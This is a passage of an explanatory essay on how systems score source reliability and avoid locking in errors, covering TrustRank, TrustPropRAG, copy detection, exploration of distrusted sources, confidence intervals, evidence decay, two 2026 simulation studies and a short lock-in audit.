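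People can check fewer answers if the program uses the results to set its starting weights. The truth-discovery survey by Li, Gao and colleagues also mentions this use of labelled answers. Suppose people check one disputed answer and two from questions 5 to 8. The copiers are right on two of the three, so they get a weight of 1/3 each, while D and E get 1. The correct answers then win every disputed question by 2 to 1. Three checks therefore achieve as much as four would otherwise, but only if they include a disputed question. If the three questions were chosen at random, they would include no disputed ones one time in six, and the error would remain.

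Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, used a few sites that people had checked, called seeds, as anchors for the web. They assumed that good sites seldom link to bad ones, so trust can spread from the seeds along links. The formula works like EigenTrust's, with seeds in place of the pre-trusted peers. The six invented pages that raised page D's score in the PageRank example would not raise it here, because no chain of links leads to them from a seed and so they have no trust to pass on.

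Seeds are most useful when many other sites can be reached from them. To find such seeds, the researchers ran PageRank with every link reversed. Spam sites ranked highly, partly because some spammers had copied an entire web directory, so the researchers dropped any site that the major directories didn't list. They then checked the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178, choosing only sites with an identifiable organisation behind them, such as a university, because those seemed less likely to deteriorate. The hand check covered about one in every 25,000 of the 31 million sites in the data.

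Gyöngyi and colleagues divided the sites into 20 groups by rank, and one of them spent weeks judging a sample from each group. Almost 20% of the usable sites in PageRank's second-highest group were spam, while TrustRank's top five groups contained virtually none. However, the anchors didn't help separate good from bad among the more than 13 million sites with no incoming links, because any such site that wasn't a seed had a TrustRank of zero.

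Seeds also introduce bias. Wu, Goel and Davison show in *Topical TrustRank* that subjects with many seeds collect more trust, so a spam page may outrank a good page on a subject with few seeds if its owner tricks one sports site into linking to it. They calculated trust separately for each subject and then combined the scores, which cut spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with TrustRank. They also warn that a spammer can take over a seed's web address after it expires, so someone has to keep checking the seeds too.

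### Spreading a little feedback

TrustPropRAG, the system by Li and Chen, applies the idea to retrieval-augmented generation. It compares documents in pairs and records whether they support or contradict each other, or come from the same source. Each document *i* has a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1, and the program chooses the scores that minimise

Σ wᵢⱼ(τᵢ − τⱼ)² + Σ wᵢⱼ(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² + λ Σ (τᵢ − yᵢ)².

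The first sum covers pairs that support each other or share a source, and pulls their scores together. The second covers pairs that contradict each other, and pushes one score up and the other down. The third covers documents that users have rated, with *y* close to 1 for reliable documents and close to 0 for unreliable ones. The weight wᵢⱼ is the program's confidence that it has classified the pair correctly, and λ sets how much the ratings count.

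The ratings are essential. Replacing τ with 1 − τ for every document doesn't change the first two sums, so the relations between documents fit a solution and its exact opposite equally well. Truth discovery has the same problem with yes/no questions.

Suppose three copies of a false article contradict two accurate articles, and a user rates one of the accurate articles exactly 1. The total can reach its minimum of zero only if both accurate articles score 1 and all the copies score 0, and the same would hold with 300 copies. But if the user had rated that article 0, all the scores would reverse. A single user rating can therefore overcome any amount of copying, but a wrong one can mislead the system about a whole group of documents.

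Li and Chen tested the system on three collections of about 800 to 1,000 documents each, with false documents planted for half of the questions. When 30% of documents had ratings, its accuracy was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than that of the best rival method. The rivals had no ratings, so comparing versions of the system better shows how much spreading the ratings helps. The table gives results from two of the collections, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers.

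| Version | Correct answers | Accurate documents among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 31% | 51% |
| Ratings affect only the rated documents | 36% | 62% |
| Ratings spread through support and contradiction | 44% | 79% |
| Ratings also spread between documents from the same source | 49% | 92% |

The result in the last row is probably too favourable. These two collections don't record where documents came from, so the researchers invented sources, each with only accurate documents or only false ones. A rating for one document therefore showed whether every other document from that source was accurate, which is seldom possible with real sources. The result in the third row doesn't depend on the invented sources and still shows a clear gain.

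In one test, ratings for 10% of the documents produced most of the improvement. Even when 40% of the ratings were wrong, the system did better than with no ratings. However, the researchers chose the rated documents at random. In practice, users react to answers, so their feedback covers only documents the system already retrieves.

Finding the relations took between 10 and 18 minutes, and calculating the scores took less than half a second. Since the program compares every pair, a collection ten times as large would need about a hundred times as many comparisons, which would take 16 to 30 hours at the same speed.

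### Detecting copies

Anchors supply correct answers to questions where copying has distorted the result, while copy detection removes the extra votes that copied answers add. Dong and colleagues detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two good sources will agree on many true answers without copying, but if a question has a hundred possible wrong answers, two independent sources will rarely give the same wrong answer.

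Let ε be the chance that a source's own answer is wrong, *n* the number of possible wrong answers, and *c* the share of a copier's answers that it copies. Each answer that two sources share changes the odds that one copied the other. The table uses the settings from the researchers' test on bookshops (ε = 0.2, *c* = 0.8 and *n* = 100), then changes *n* to 1.

| The two sources give | Odds of copying multiply by | With 100 wrong answers | With one wrong answer |
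|---|---|---|---|
| the same true answer | (1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| the same false answer | (cn + ε − cε)/ε | 400 | 4.2 |
| different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The method is meant for questions with several possible wrong answers. On yes/no questions, a shared error is much weaker evidence of copying, but many shared errors together can still be strong evidence. In the five-source table, A and B share four errors and six true answers. Starting from a 20% probability of copying, as in the bookshop test, the formula gives a 99.6% probability of copying between A and B. For D and E, which never make the same mistake, it gives 4%. If the program then counts A, B and C as one voter, the correct answers win the disputed questions by 2 to 1, and all ten answers are right on the first vote.

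That calculation depends on knowing which answers are errors. If the program takes the winners of a plain vote as true, D and E appear to share four errors, and their probability of copying rises to 87%. For A and B it falls to 61%, because they now seem to share only true answers. The program would then rate the two honest sources as more likely to be copying than the actual copiers. Dong and colleagues discount each vote by the chance that it copies one already counted, but the copiers would still win the disputed questions by about 1.8 to 1.3. Copy detection that relies on the results of a plain vote can therefore reinforce the errors it is meant to correct.

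As a remedy, the researchers estimate copying before the first vote, allowing for each shared answer to be true or false. A simple calculation of this kind puts the chance of copying at 86% between A and B and 11% between D and E, and the correct answers then win 1.9 to 1.4.

Independent agreement can look like copying in other ways. If two independent sources agree on 20 true answers, a program that uses a 20% error rate for every source will calculate a 91% probability of copying. With a learned error rate of 1% for these two, the probability drops to about 23%, because accurate sources usually agree. Independent sources can also share a common misconception. A refined version of the method treats popular wrong answers as weaker evidence of copying. Discounting sources that share a misconception does little harm, though, since their errors aren't independent anyway.

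In the bookshop data, which cover 877 online shops and 1,263 books, a plain vote identified the authors correctly for 71% of the books in a hand-checked sample. Estimating the shops' accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying alone raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Using both took 186 seconds instead of 0.2, mainly because that method compares pairs of shops over many rounds.

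Careful cheats can evade copy detection. Dong and colleagues simulated groups trying to impose false answers on a system with 25 other sources. Even 1,000 cheats who copied everything from one another did not change any answers. But four were enough to change an answer if the source they copied was right about everything else and each of them chose a fifth of its answers at random. Imposing five false answers took more than 700 such cheats, because each additional shared error made the copying easier to detect.

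### Consulting distrusted sources

These safeguards don't help if the system has stopped reading the sources that could correct it. Pandey and colleagues proposed a way for search engines to keep sampling obscure pages. The engine keeps its first *k* − 1 results in place. For each later position, it has probability *r* of taking the next page from a randomly ordered pool; otherwise, it takes the next page in the usual ranking.

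With *k* = 2 and *r* = 0.1, a list of ten results contains 0.9 pages from the pool on average. If the pool holds 1,000 pages, each one gets into the top ten about once every 1,100 searches. Most of those pages may be poor, and they push down pages that people already know to be good, so the randomness has to stay small.

The researchers tested a simpler form on a website of jokes and quotations with 962 volunteers over 45 days. The site ranked items by how funny earlier visitors had found them. For one of two groups, it placed new items just below position 20 instead of letting them rise only through votes. The share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in that group. Visitors can tell at once whether a joke is funny, though, while they might vote for a false claim because it sounds plausible.

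The choice of pages for the pool also matters. In one version, the pool contains only pages that none of the monitored users has visited, which gives newcomers a chance but doesn't help a source that has already started badly. In another version, any page can enter.

A system that scores its sources could explore by sending 1% of questions to a low-scoring source. Thirty checks would then take about 3,000 questions. If the usual source is right 70% of the time and the low-scoring one 50%, users would get about six fewer correct answers over those thirty checks. If the low-scoring source is actually right 90% of the time, they would get about six more, and the checks would reveal a better source. The system could avoid the risk of giving worse answers by asking both sources and showing users only the usual source's answer, provided it can find out later which was right.

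Unequal attention also distorts running totals, as it did in the patrol software. *Reweighting* corrects this by dividing each result by the probability that the system would consult the source. Suppose a system has 3,000 questions to answer. It consults source A, which is right 60% of the time, on 99% of them, and source B, which is right 90% of the time, on the other 1%. A gives 1,782 correct answers and B gives 27. Dividing these totals by 0.99 and 0.01 gives 1,800 and 2,700, which are 60% and 90% of 3,000.

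The corrected total for the second source is much less certain, because each of its answers now counts as 100.

A *confidence interval* shows how much of a score could be due to luck. The next table uses Wilson's formula, a standard method that also works for short records.

| Record | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 right out of 2 | 0% | 0–66% |
| 3 right out of 3 | 100% | 44–100% |
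| 27 right out of 30 | 90% | 74–97% |
| 270 right out of 300 | 90% | 86–93% |

The two ends of the interval suit different decisions. When the system chooses which source to believe, ranking by the lower end prevents a source with three lucky answers from outranking one with a long record. When it chooses which source to check next, the upper end is better because it favours sources that might turn out to be good. A system that uses the lower end for both will rarely test new sources.

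Intervals don't protect against biased checks. At the wrong fixed point of the five-source example, source A matches every accepted answer. After 1,000 more questions of the same kind, the interval for A's reliability would run from 99.6% to 100%, although the true value is 60%.

### Forgetting old evidence

A source can change after the system has judged it, for example when a newspaper gets a new owner. Suppose a source was right 50% of the time over its first 100 checks and is now right 90% of the time. A simple average would need another 700 checks to reach 85%. If each new check reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 2%, the average reaches 85% after about 100 new checks.

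The drawback of forgetting old results is that a long record stops counting for much. Suppose a source has been right 95% of the time over 10,000 checks and then gets ten wrong in a row, perhaps because of a temporary fault or false feedback. Its simple average barely changes, but if each new check reduces the weight of earlier ones by 2%, its score drops to 78%. Forgetting also helps a source that used to cheat, because its past offences count for less over time.

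A system can let old evidence fade as new checks arrive or as time passes. If it fades only with new checks, a source that the system no longer reads keeps its bad score for good. Fading with time lets the system gradually treat the source as unknown again and give it another trial. Neither method helps with the estimation loop in the five-source table, because a program that forgot all its scores and returned to equal weights would repeat the mistake.

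### Systems that revise credibility as they go

*Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to build correction into a system that never sees the true answers. The researchers simulated 100 agents, each run by a language model, that repeatedly decided which of two research fields deserved funding. They arbitrarily made quantum physics the "true" field, which progressed faster for the same funding. Seventy agents started out favouring the false field, 20 favoured the true one but could be persuaded otherwise, and ten favoured the true one and were very hard to sway. The agents saw progress only through noisy signals that popularity also affected.

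Each agent has a credibility score *c*, initially 1, and its influence on funding is its confidence multiplied by e^(2c). After each round, the score changes to

c + 0.1 × (change in the field's signal) × e^(−0.5r),

where *r* is the share of funding that goes to the field the agent supports. The signal rises when a field's share grows, especially if its supporters have high credibility, and a penalty applies to fast growth without such supporters. The last factor rewards people who back a field early. An agent whose field has 30% of the funding gains 22% more from the same change in the signal than one whose field has 70%.

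The researchers compared Credibility Governance with three alternatives: equal votes with visible popularity, votes weighted by a stake that grows when the chosen field progresses, and equal votes with no social signal. Averaged across ten runs of 30 rounds each, Credibility Governance moved most support to the true field. Support drifted away from the true field under the two alternatives that displayed popularity, and moved toward it slowly under the one with no social signal. Credibility Governance also recovered best after a burst of misinformation.

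He and colleagues define three measures that other studies of lock-in could use:

- **Early lock-in** is the share of runs in which the false option reaches a high level of support within the first few rounds and the true option hasn't reached that level by the end.
- **Path dependence** is the variance in final support between runs with the same starting conditions but different random noise.
- **Correction lag** is the number of rounds between the point when public evidence begins to favour the true option and the point when its support reaches a target.

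Credibility Governance reduced all three, most clearly at moderate levels of noise. With extreme noise, every method did little better than chance.

These results call for caution because the ten stubborn agents anchor the true side, and apart from deliberate attackers, none of the tests includes an equally firm group on the false side. A rule that rewards early supporters of a growing minority might also help a firm group that is wrong.

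The published formulas are also hard to reconcile with the results. In the first stage of research, a field's progress is only random noise, and with the stated settings the field would have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching the second stage within 30 rounds. Yet the reported runs go through all three stages. The settings also limit the effect of credibility. An agent that keeps supporting the same field can gain only about 0.1 in credibility, which raises its influence by at most about 22%. For 30 agents to outvote 70, each would need 2.3 times the influence of the others. Either most of the correction comes from agents changing their minds, or the simulation differs from the formulas.

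*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes Monitor-Trust-Regulator, a design for a single learner that has to decide how far to trust its training feedback. The monitor tracks how steadily the learner's behaviour is developing. A second component turns this into a trust weight between 0 and 1 for each experience, and the regulator multiplies the learning step by that weight. Trust changes more slowly than the learner, so a few odd results have little effect on it.

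The main tests used a simulated two-legged running robot that learns from rewards. In one, the researchers reversed every reward for the first 30% of training and then restored the true rewards. Trust fell at first and recovered afterwards. In another test, they replaced 30% of rewards with random numbers during the middle of training, and trust settled at a lower level until the clean rewards returned. Training took about 4.2% longer.

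The effect on performance was less clear. With random reward corruption, the average score rose from 805 to 854, well within the variation between runs, though the worst result improved from 383 to 634. When corruption occurred only in certain situations, the average rose much more, from 1,054 to 1,914.

These tests show that a learner can regain trust in feedback, but this learner kept receiving rewards however little it trusted them. A system that stops consulting a distrusted source wouldn't receive new feedback from it that could restore that trust. The feedback in the experiment also had no named sources, so the results don't show whether a language model would stop trusting a familiar website.

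Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise ten classes, with two mislabelled for the first 30% of training. The network's uncertainty dropped during that phase and stayed low after its accuracy recovered to about 98%. The researchers interpret this as a hidden form of lock-in. I find that unconvincing, because a network that has learned the correct labels well should also be confident.

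### A short audit

An operator can audit a system for lock-in without knowing how it computes its scores, as long as they can run a copy with different settings and sources. The audit needs a set of questions with known answers that the system hasn't used.

1. **Restart it from different places.** Run the copy several times on the same sources, giving a different group extra weight at the start each time. (Raising all the weights equally doesn't test anything.) People should then check the answers that differ between runs. In the five-source example, starting from equal weights and starting with double weight on D and E give different answers to questions 1 to 4 only, which are exactly where an anchor is useful.
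2. **Reverse the evidence.** Choose one source that the system trusts and one that it distrusts. From a certain point on, make the first one wrong and the second one right, and count how many questions pass before their scores change places. As in the reversal experiment suggested for language models, a fresh copy that sees only the new evidence provides the comparison that separates a delay from lock-in. Both copies must choose their sources in the usual way, or the test could miss a selection loop.
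3. **Remove one group of sources.** Take out all but one of the sources that share an owner, a supplier or an unusual number of errors, and recalculate everything from the start. Removing B and C from the five-source table changes four answers. Removing D and E changes none, so the two best sources have no influence on the result. The recalculation has to begin with equal weights, because under the old ones A alone would still outvote D and E.

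An answer that changes in the third test may have been right originally. For example, removing most of the share-price websites that copied one accurate supplier could have made some answers worse. Changed answers therefore have to be compared with the known answers, or a person has to check the disputed ones.
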